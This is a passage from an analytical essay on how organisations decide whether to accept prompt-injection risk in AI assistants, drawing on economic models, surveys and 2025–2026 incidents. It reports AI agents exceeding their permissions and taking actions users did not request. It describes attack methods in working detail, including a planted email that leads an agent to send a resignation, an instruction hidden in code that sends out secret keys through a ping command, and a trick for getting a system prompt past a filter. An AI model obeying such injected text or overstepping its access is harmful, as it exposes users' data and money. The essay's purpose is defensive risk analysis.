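These sums leave out who bears the loss. If strangers obtain customers' addresses, some of the harm falls on the customers, who get none of the £600,000 and may never receive compensation from the retailer. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore accept too much risk. Averages are also a poor guide when a single loss could ruin a company or destroy its reputation. In another NIST example, a manufacturer faces a 37% chance of a $1 million loss if it connects its factory controls to the internet. Its chief executive will not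 tolerate anything that could damage customers' trust, so the board bans the connection and gives up the convenience of remote maintenance.

### How much protection is worth buying

Economists have studied how much risk a company should leave in place. The best-known model dates from 2002 and is the work of Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb of the University of Maryland. A company faces a possible loss $L$ and starts with a probability $v$ of suffering it. If the company spends $z$ on security, the probability falls to $S(z, v)$. The company wants to minimise its total cost, which is what it spends plus the loss it still expects:

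$$z + S(z, v)\,L.$$

Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra pound spent on security reduces the risk by less than the one before. The company should keep spending until an extra pound reduces the expected loss by only one pound, because beyond that point, removing risk costs more than the loss it prevents. For the two families of functions they studied, the best amount to spend never exceeds $1/e$, or about 37%, of the expected loss without any spending. For an expected loss of £250,000, the limit is about £92,000.

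The best amount for the retailer to spend may be less than that. Suppose spending £25,000 would halve its expected loss and spending £50,000 would cut it to a third, with returns shrinking in the same way after that. The best choice is then to spend about £54,000 and accept a remaining expected loss of £79,000. (The original model covers one possible breach, so applying it to a year's expected losses is an approximation.) On this view, accepting some risk is part of good security management.

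The answer is only as accurate as the estimate of the starting risk. If the expected loss without protection is £1.5 million, the retailer should spend about £169,000. If too little testing leads it to trust the lower figure and spend £54,000, it will face a remaining expected loss of £474,000. Its total cost will be about £166,000 higher than it could have been, a difference that would pay for a lot more testing.

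Some of the model's other assumptions suit prompt injection poorly. It assumes that the threat stays the same whatever the company's defences, but real attackers adapt. It also assumes that the company considers only its own average loss, not harm to others. The smooth decline in risk fits a filter better than a permission rule, because restricting the lookup tool might cost very little and remove most of the danger at once.

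### Why a better model can justify less use

Gordon and Loeb took the starting risk as given, but a company partly creates that risk when it decides what an AI system may do. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, builds this decision into a model. A company chooses how widely to deploy AI, $\alpha$, and how much to spend on defending it, $d$. Its profit is

$$\pi = (\theta + \mu)\,\alpha - \frac{\alpha^2}{2} - \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + d}\,\lambda\alpha\theta - d.$$

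Here $\theta$ is the AI's capability, $\mu$ is how well the company has prepared its working practices, and $\lambda$ is how much damage a breach does, which depends partly on how well the company contains it. The first term is the benefit of using AI, and the second subtracts the growing cost of fitting it into the business. The third is the expected loss from a breach. Its fraction is the chance of a breach, which rises with deployment and falls with spending on defence, and the rest is the damage, which grows with deployment and capability.

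The key assumption is that the company gives a more capable system wider access to data and more authority to act, and that its controls have not caught up. A retailer might start with an assistant that only looks up orders, then buy a better model and let it also change addresses and issue refunds. The new model is more useful, but an attacker who takes control of it can do more harm.

When $\lambda\theta$ is at least 1, the most profitable level of deployment is

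$$\alpha^{*} = \theta + \mu + 1 - 2\sqrt{\lambda\theta}.$$

The table gives some values of $\alpha^{*}$ for a company with $\mu = 4$. The units are arbitrary, so only the pattern matters.

| AI capability (θ) | Best deployment with no cyber risk | With weak containment (λ = 4) | With strong containment (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| 9 | 13 | 2 | 8 |
| 16 | 20 | 5 | 13 |

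In Choi's model, when containment is weak, raising AI capability from 1 to 4 halves the best level of deployment. Choi calls this the deployment paradox. The company also has to spend 3 units on defence instead of 2, even though it uses AI half as much. That spending reduces the chance of a breach from 50% to 25%, but each breach would do more damage. Profit is half the square of deployment, so the company would be better off keeping the older system unless the new one had a capability above 9. When containment is strong, better AI always justifies wider use.

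Choi presents the link between capability and access as a condition for the result and does not claim that it holds for all AI systems. The paper cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 74% of organisations gave AI agents more privileges than the agents needed. This shows that excessive access is common, but not that more capable agents get more of it. Newer AI models also tend to resist prompt injection better, an important benefit that Choi's model leaves out. A retailer that upgraded its AI model without widening its access could well become safer.

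The model still gives a good reason to end an acceptance when the system changes. A risk owner who approved an assistant that looked up orders has not approved one that issues refunds, even if both have the same name and the second did better in tests. Choi also shows that a company may sensibly leave some weaknesses in its access controls because rebuilding them quickly gets very expensive. But like the 2002 model, this one assumes the company knows its expected loss from a breach, so it doesn't help an owner whose only evidence is 50 failed attacks.

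### Who makes the decision

The consulting firm PwC concludes that no single model for assigning responsibility for AI risk has emerged (Muncaster, 2026, *AI Threats Top Cybersecurity Preparedness Gap, PwC Finds*). In its survey of 3,934 business and technology leaders in 71 countries, published in October, 29% said that accountability lay with the chief information officer, the chief technology officer or the technology function. Another 26% named a dedicated AI leader or team, and 17% named the chief information security officer or the security function.

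Each company could have one clear owner and differ from the others only in whom it chose, so the split doesn't prove that companies are confused. But more than half of respondents placed accountability with technology or AI leaders, whose work often includes introducing AI. These leaders know the systems well but may also want to see them launched. The three published answers leave out 28% of respondents, some of whom may have named the business unit that uses the system, as in NIST's example.

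CISOs seem to get much of the work of managing AI risk even where someone else is accountable for it. Censuswide surveyed 1,600 CISOs for the security company Proofpoint's 2026 report, and 79% said their employers expected them to manage AI risks without a proportional increase in resources or expertise (Pogorelec, 2026, *AI adoption brings new security headaches for already stretched CISOs*). Proofpoint's Patrick Joyce said of CISOs, "They can't own the risk alone" (Jones, 2026, *CISOs are feeling the security burden of accelerated AI use*).

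CISOs have an interest in saying they need more resources, and Proofpoint sells products to them. The PwC survey also found that 84% of security and finance leaders expected security budgets to rise. CISOs could still lack resources if the work is growing faster than their budgets. In that case, a CISO may be unable to pay for the tests that an accountable technology chief needs before accepting a risk.

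Leaders seem to know that AI systems in general are vulnerable. In the PwC survey, 52% named attacks on AI as their biggest gap in preparedness. But this doesn't mean they know how often attacks work on their own assistant. The SANS survey suggested that leaders can also be more optimistic than their staff about how well their organisation manages the risk. In the PwC survey, 44% of CISOs said that a lack of skills in overseeing AI was a major barrier to giving agents more autonomy, which suggests that some organisations are holding back because they cannot judge the risk.

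Research on responsible AI gives more detail on how these decisions look to staff who work under the leaders making them. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 peer-reviewed studies and found that awareness had grown and responsible AI work had become more professional and routine, but training and support were still lacking. This is moderate evidence that awareness alone would not solve the problem.

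The studies show much less about what leaders knew. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and 28 used surveys, but only three observed people at work and two ran controlled experiments. An engineer can tell an interviewer that her boss rejected a delay, but she may not know which test results he had read or what other risks he was weighing. Most of the studies included participants from the United States and only nine included anyone from Asia, so the findings may not apply everywhere. To learn whether leaders accept risks knowingly, researchers would need to see the documents leaders received before deciding. Two decisions that became public partly show what leaders knew.

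### OpenAI's Atlas browser

OpenAI released Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent, in October 2025. In agent mode, the model views pages, clicks and types much as the user would, often on websites where the user is logged in. At launch, OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, publicly described the company's defences against prompt injection. Fortune (2025) reported that these included systems to detect and block attacks quickly, a "logged out mode" that keeps the agent away from the user's accounts, and a "Watch Mode" for sensitive sites. Users soon shared successful attacks. When Fortune asked for a response, OpenAI referred it to Stuckey's comments.

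Two months later, in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI said that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully "solved" and that agent mode created more ways to attack a user. It compared the problem to online scams, which people can reduce but not eliminate.

The post also describes how OpenAI looks for weaknesses by training a model to attack the browser agent. The attacking model learns from its successes and failures, a method called reinforcement learning. It works in a loop like PyRIT's, but a simulator also shows it the agent's private reasoning. Some of its attacks steered the agent through dozens or hundreds of steps, and some used strategies that had not come up in OpenAI's human red teaming or in reports from outsiders.

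In one demonstration, an attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against such attacks and strengthened the safeguards around it. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks*, the updated agent detected the injection and warned the user.

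This is much closer to informed acceptance than a memo based on 50 failed attacks. OpenAI named the risk, gave examples of the harm, kept searching for new attacks and explained why it thought the product was worth having anyway. It may also have internally estimated the likelihood and loss and named a risk owner, but the post doesn't include those details.

The users who bear much of the loss have less information. OpenAI did not publish a success rate for attacks on Atlas, and a spokesperson declined to say whether the update had measurably reduced successful attacks. Someone deciding whether to let Atlas read a work inbox so could not tell whether one malicious email in a hundred would succeed or one in a million. Such rates are imperfect because they depend on the attackers' skill, but developers can provide them, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4.6 two months later.

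OpenAI also advises users to stay logged out where possible, to check carefully before confirming a purchase or an email, and to avoid broad requests such as asking the agent to handle their inbox without saying how. The advice is sensible, but it makes the agent less convenient and relies on people staying alert while they approve routine requests. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* that some experts questioned whether agents could ever operate safely across the open web. OpenAI responds that it can keep making attacks harder and more expensive. That may be a good reason to release the browser, but each user still has to decide which accounts to trust it with.

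### The exception at CISA

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps protect the US government's networks and the country's critical infrastructure. In January 2026, Politico reported that its acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, had uploaded sensitive contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer, setting off several automated security warnings. The documents were not classified but were marked "for official use only", according to TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT*. CISA's parent department, the Department of Homeland Security, barred most of its employees from using the tool.

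CISA spokesperson Marci McCarthy told MeriTalk that Gottumukkala "was granted permission to use ChatGPT with DHS controls in place" and that his use was "short-term and limited". The agency said it blocked ChatGPT by default but had given some employees temporary exceptions, and that he last used the tool under his exception in mid-July 2025. Politico reported that the latest warnings came in the first week of August. Either one of these dates is wrong or he kept using ChatGPT after the last use CISA acknowledged.

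According to CISA, the exception was approved, temporary and subject to controls, which are some of the features of a sound acceptance of risk. An agency might reasonably let a few people try a new tool before deciding whether to allow it more widely. Other employees also received exceptions, which counts against the idea that this one depended purely on rank. The warnings suggest that at least one control worked, although a warning about an upload may come too late to keep the document private.

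The statement didn't say why he needed the public version of ChatGPT, who approved the exception or which documents he was allowed to upload. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether anyone weighed the risk or whether staff found it hard to refuse the head of the agency. It would help to know whether a junior employee with the same task would have received the same permission on the same terms, and whether the approver was free to say no.

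Senator Charles Grassley (2026), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked for much of the missing information in a letter to Gottumukkala on 5 February. He requested the reasons for the exception, the records supporting its approval, any guidance on its scope, a copy of every uploaded document and the findings of an internal DHS review. He also asked whether anyone had contacted OpenAI about removing the documents. A page or two accepting the risk in writing before the first upload would have answered the questions about reasons and scope.

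Later that month, DHS moved Gottumukkala to a headquarters post and Nick Andersen replaced him as acting director, as Axios' *CISA acting director shifted to new role at DHS* (2026) reported. A senior DHS official told MeriTalk that Gottumukkala had done "a remarkable job in a thankless task". The timing alone doesn't show that the uploads led to the move.

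## Whether system design can reduce the need for expert staff

Once the retailer's lookup tool returned only the sender's own records, the risk owner could sensibly accept the assistant after just 50 tests, because a successful attack could do so little damage. People who favour better design over better training want more changes like that one, because they make it matter less whether the tester was thorough or the risk owner understood the results. The retailer still needed someone to notice that the original lookup tool was too powerful.

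### Four measures on the email assistant

Suppose the retailer rebuilds its assistant. The model that reads emails no longer has any tools and can only fill in a form with an order number, a type of complaint from a fixed list and the amount the customer wants. Ordinary software uses the form to look up the order and decide whether to request a refund. A second model writes the reply from the form and the order record, without access to the email. The payment software enforces its own limits, and an employee must approve any refund over £50.

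| Measure | Mistake that now does little harm | Mistake that still matters |
|---|---|---|
| Give the assistant only the permissions it needs, such as access to the sender's own orders | A tester never tries a malicious PDF, but the assistant cannot reach other customers' records | A developer connects the assistant through the finance account again |
| Keep outsiders' text away from tools that spend money or send data | The filter's designers forget PDFs, but a hidden instruction reaches only a model that fills in forms | A developer adds a free-text box to the form, or treats delivery notes as trusted because they sit in the retailer's own database |
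| Enforce limits in ordinary code | The risk owner trusts the filter too much, but no refund can exceed the price of the order | A manager sets the daily total at £50,000, or nobody applies it to gift cards |
| Have an employee approve costly refunds | A developer forgets a rule, but the employee notices an odd refund | The employee approves without looking, or sees only the assistant's own summary |

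A hidden note can still make the reading model fill in the form wrongly. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that hostile text can corrupt the details of an action even when the agent follows no outside instructions. At the retailer, an attacker could use such a note to claim falsely that a parcel never arrived, but any customer can already do that by phone.

Some experimental evidence favours ordinary code over defences inside the model. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, hid three secrets in a model's standing instructions. An attacking model then tried to extract them, rewriting its attempts for up to 500 rounds of ten. Warnings in the instructions failed by round 49, tags around the user's text by round 84, and a ranking of instructions by priority at round 247. A filter in ordinary code, which blocked any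 reply that repeated text from the instructions, let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. (That is the paper's total, although the six runs of 5,000 it describes would make 30,000.)

The test almost guaranteed that result because the scoring program counted only the text that the filter blocked, namely exact copies of a secret, the bot's name or a run of at least seven words. A secret spelled out with a hyphen after each letter could have got past both the filter and the scoring program. Deep and colleagues also suggest keeping secrets out of the instructions where possible, which is more reliable because the model then has nothing to reveal. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing. They tested whether a model would reveal secrets, not whether an agent would misuse its tools.

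### The model as an untrusted component

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues for distrusting the model and putting the deciding check outside it. To support this, it sorts eleven real attacks on AI products by the security principles they violated. In all eleven, information flowed where it shouldn't have. The paper's summary table lists excessive permissions in six attacks and a failure to allow for human weakness in only two. The second figure understates the role of human error, because the other nine attacks also exploited mistakes made by the specialists who designed the products.

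In one attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the attacker hid an instruction in a code file telling the agent to read secret keys and put them in the address of a "ping", a command that checks whether another computer is reachable. To look up that address, the user's machine sent a query containing the keys to a server that the attacker controlled. Claude Code asked for approval before many commands that could send data to unknown places, but its developers had mistakenly included ping in the list of exempt commands, which exposed every user who relied on that list.

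The paper describes its principles as hard to apply to agents. A phone app and the retailer's assistant each do a fixed job, so their developers can list the permissions they need once. A general-purpose agent gets a different job with each request, so its permissions have to change too. A second model could choose them, but attackers might manipulate that model as well. Rules such as "do not share sensitive data" are also hard to turn into code, because what counts as sensitive depends on the context.

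Software can try to track where information came from by labelling it, but a model mixes everything it reads. If the model reads an email and an order record together, the software has to label the model's output as derived from both. Suppose the retailer had kept its original single-model assistant and banned any outgoing message that an outsider's text had influenced. The assistant could then never answer an email, so the retailer would have to allow exceptions, and someone would have to decide which ones were safe.

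Recent models also resist attack better than the paper's assumption might suggest. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, attackers had ten tries at each of 72 indirect prompt injections. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average against its latest models, even with permission checks switched off. With an automated check on each action, none of the 720 attempts against each of three Claude models succeeded. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19% of attempts succeeded with full access and 5.8% with OpenAI's automated reviewer. In this test, the choice of model mattered more than the added check.

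A retailer shouldn't conclude that it can trust the model alone. The attacks were optimised against an older Claude model and did not adapt to the new ones. If the ten tries at each scenario tended to succeed or fail together, the 720 tries against each model are closer to 72 independent tests, and the attacks' true success rate could still be about 4% despite the clean result.

### What restrictions cost in usefulness

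*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that controls outside the model can take engineering time, slow a system down and block legitimate work. Anthropic has partly measured these drawbacks for Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model, the classifier, checks risky actions so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. A quick first pass flags suspicious actions, and a slower pass reconsiders them.

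Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the first pass alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from its employees' work. The second pass cut this to 0.4%. In a session where 200 harmless actions reach the classifier, that is about one wrong block instead of 17. This matters because Claude Code goes back to asking the user after 20 blocks in a session.

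Reducing interruptions also increased the number of missed dangers. On 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, the first pass missed 6.6% and the full system missed 17%. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The classifier is also a model, so its errors are harder to predict than those of the retailer's refund limit.

Before the retailer switches on its new rules, it can measure how often they would block genuine refunds. If it runs last year's 20,000 genuine refunds through the rules and they block 1%, it should expect about 200 honest customers a year to need help from an employee.

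Inconvenient controls also provide less security, because people find ways around them. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission prompts switched off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of its command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without approval. In Anthropic's breakdown, rules allowing any command accounted for 5%, and rules nearly as broad accounted for another 43%. At the retailer, employees tired of approving £60 refunds might ask a developer to raise the limit to £500.

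### Approval depends on attention

Claude Code users approved 93% of permission requests according to Anthropic's earlier article, and 97% according to its August 2026 article. *The human in the loop illusion*, from the security practitioners' newsletter Resilient Cyber, treats the 93% figure as a sign that human review is not working as a real safeguard.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself show whether a reviewer catches dangerous requests. If five of 1,000 requests were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of the total. A reviewer who rejected 30 harmless requests and approved all five dangerous ones would approve 97%. The rate depends mainly on how many requests are safe, so a reviewer's skill has to be measured on requests known to be dangerous.

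In a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one permission request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Only 13.6% of them refused the command, while a classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

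Having a person review commands as well as the classifier would have helped very little. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, and people caught only six that it missed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%, but it would have meant interrupting everyone.

These testers were working in a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose. A developer reviewing a command that could delete the company's live database might be more careful. Anthropic also gains when customers leave its agent running for longer, and the article promotes a 25% rise in completed code changes among business users of auto mode. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is large, and reviewers became less vigilant as requests piled up, as one would expect if they were tired. The study is good evidence that people review frequent, routine requests badly, but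 the exact figure may not apply to other workplaces.

Anthropic's data from real use are less convincing. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

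Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented before starting work. This suggests that people pay attention when a request includes something they can judge, though it doesn't show that they caught dangers, because they may have just wanted something different. The retailer should therefore ask its employee about a few large refunds a day and show the order, the price and the customer's refund history from its own database, with no summary from the assistant. It could also occasionally include a fake refund request to see whether the employee notices.

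### The Binance theft

Hackers stole $6.34 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance on 29 October 2026, according to Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool to Steal $6.3* (2026). Binance says they spent months getting into its systems through fake job interviews, a tampered developer tool and Binance's own AI tools. Muncaster (2026) describes the thieves as North Korean in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*. Betz (2026) reports in *Binance details how a fake job interview led to a $6.3B crypto* that a compromised employee computer and an internal AI tool allegedly enabled the theft.

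Attackers can use fake interviews and tampered developer tools against a company that has no AI, so the hijacked AI tool is the only reported step that concerns the security of an AI system.

Better-trained engineers might have spotted the fake interview, but attackers needed only one engineer to fall for it. If they had approached 100 engineers and each had a 2% chance of being fooled, the chance of fooling at least one would have been 87%. Training that halved each engineer's risk would have lowered that chance only to 63%.

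Narrower permissions could have mattered more, depending on what the AI tool could access. If it had only the same access as the engineer using it, hijacking it gained the attackers little beyond speed. If it had wider access, the attackers could use it to get from one compromised computer to much more of the company, and removing that extra access might have prevented or reduced the theft. A limit on how much money could leave at once would have helped however the attackers got in. An exchange of Binance's size presumably had such limits already, so it would be useful for investigators to find out how the attackers got past them.

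Leaders decide how much access an internal tool gets and who reviews it. *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn* (Cabral, 2026) reports that after the theft, Binance rebuilt systems and withdrew credentials linked to the affected engineers. The Jerusalem Post's *Binance* report adds that the company is spending more on AI-enabled detection and setting up a fund for security research. Detection would limit the damage only if it triggered a block before the money left.

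### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's systems

The security start-up Cathedral used AI agents to get into some of Anthropic's business systems in October 2026, under a programme that invites outsiders to look for weaknesses. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) describes how the agents got in through other companies' software for sales, human resources and IT. They reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal Slack messages about advanced models. Cathedral says that its agents took less than 12 hours and that the results should worry every American company.

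Anthropic confirms the break-in but says it affected only a limited set of systems and exposed no model weights, source code or customer conversations. A spokesperson said the company's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it and that the company cut off access the same day (Tangermann, 2026, in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). The company also says Cathedral first spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. Both this and Cathedral's claim that the hack took hours could be true if Cathedral counts only the successful route.

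The two companies also disagree about Cathedral's conduct. Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the national security implications, broke some of the programme's rules and did not disclose everything it had done. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum. Both companies have an interest in how serious the findings appear, since Cathedral sells AI security tools to businesses and government and Anthropic benefits if people are not alarmed. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, gave a more detached view after reviewing Cathedral's report for the Washington Post. According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of the Post's story, Stamos said the researchers had found a significant problem. He thought every company found the risk of connecting outside applications difficult to handle, but that Anthropic could have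 managed its suppliers better.

Anthropic had ample security expertise, and Cathedral's failure against Anthropic's own software suggests that this expertise helped. Its staff could not fix flaws in a supplier's code, but they could limit what each outside application could read. A sales tool without access to Slack would have exposed less, whatever its flaws. System design also seems to have limited the damage, since the intruders never reached the model weights.

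A different leadership decision might have kept the most sensitive conversations off ordinary business software. 凤凰网 also reports that an Anthropic employee who publicly resigned the month before had criticised the company for relying on such software. This shows that the concern existed inside the company, but not that leaders knew of it and accepted the risk. Leaders did choose to invite outside testing, which may be why the company learned of the weakness from a start-up's report rather than a theft. Afterwards, Anthropic disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed their fixes.

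### Who needs the skill after a redesign

The rebuilt email assistant takes less expertise to run day to day. Its tester can check a refund limit in minutes, and its risk owner can work out the largest possible loss from the limits instead of guessing how often attacks succeed. The people who list the assistant's connections, set its limits and decide on exceptions now need the expertise instead. Much of their work depends more on understanding refunds and customer records than on understanding language models, so the retailer's existing staff could probably do it with some outside help.

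Many organisations seem to struggle to control what AI agents are allowed to do. In a Cloud Security Alliance study cited by Resilient Cyber, 53% reported agents exceeding their intended permissions. Better defaults can prevent some permission mistakes for all users. For example, Claude Code's auto mode ignores users' broadest allow-rules, so a developer who wrote one for convenience no longer has to understand why it was dangerous.

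When many organisations rely on the same few specialists, one mistake can expose them all. Suppose 1,000 retailers each write their own permissions and 30% leave a serious gap, exposing 300. If they all use one specialist template with a 3% chance of such a gap, the expected number falls to 30. But the actual number would be either none or all 1,000, and an attacker who found the gap could use it against every retailer. The template's owner could also repair all 1,000 at once, so a few well-paid specialists with independent testers would be a better investment than 1,000 non-specialists working in a hurry.

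System design can best reduce the need for expert staff when an assistant does a narrow, predictable job. An agent that writes code or runs an office needs new permissions as its work changes, and someone has to keep deciding which to grant. Design can reduce how many of these decisions need expert judgement, but nobody yet knows how to write them all down in advance.
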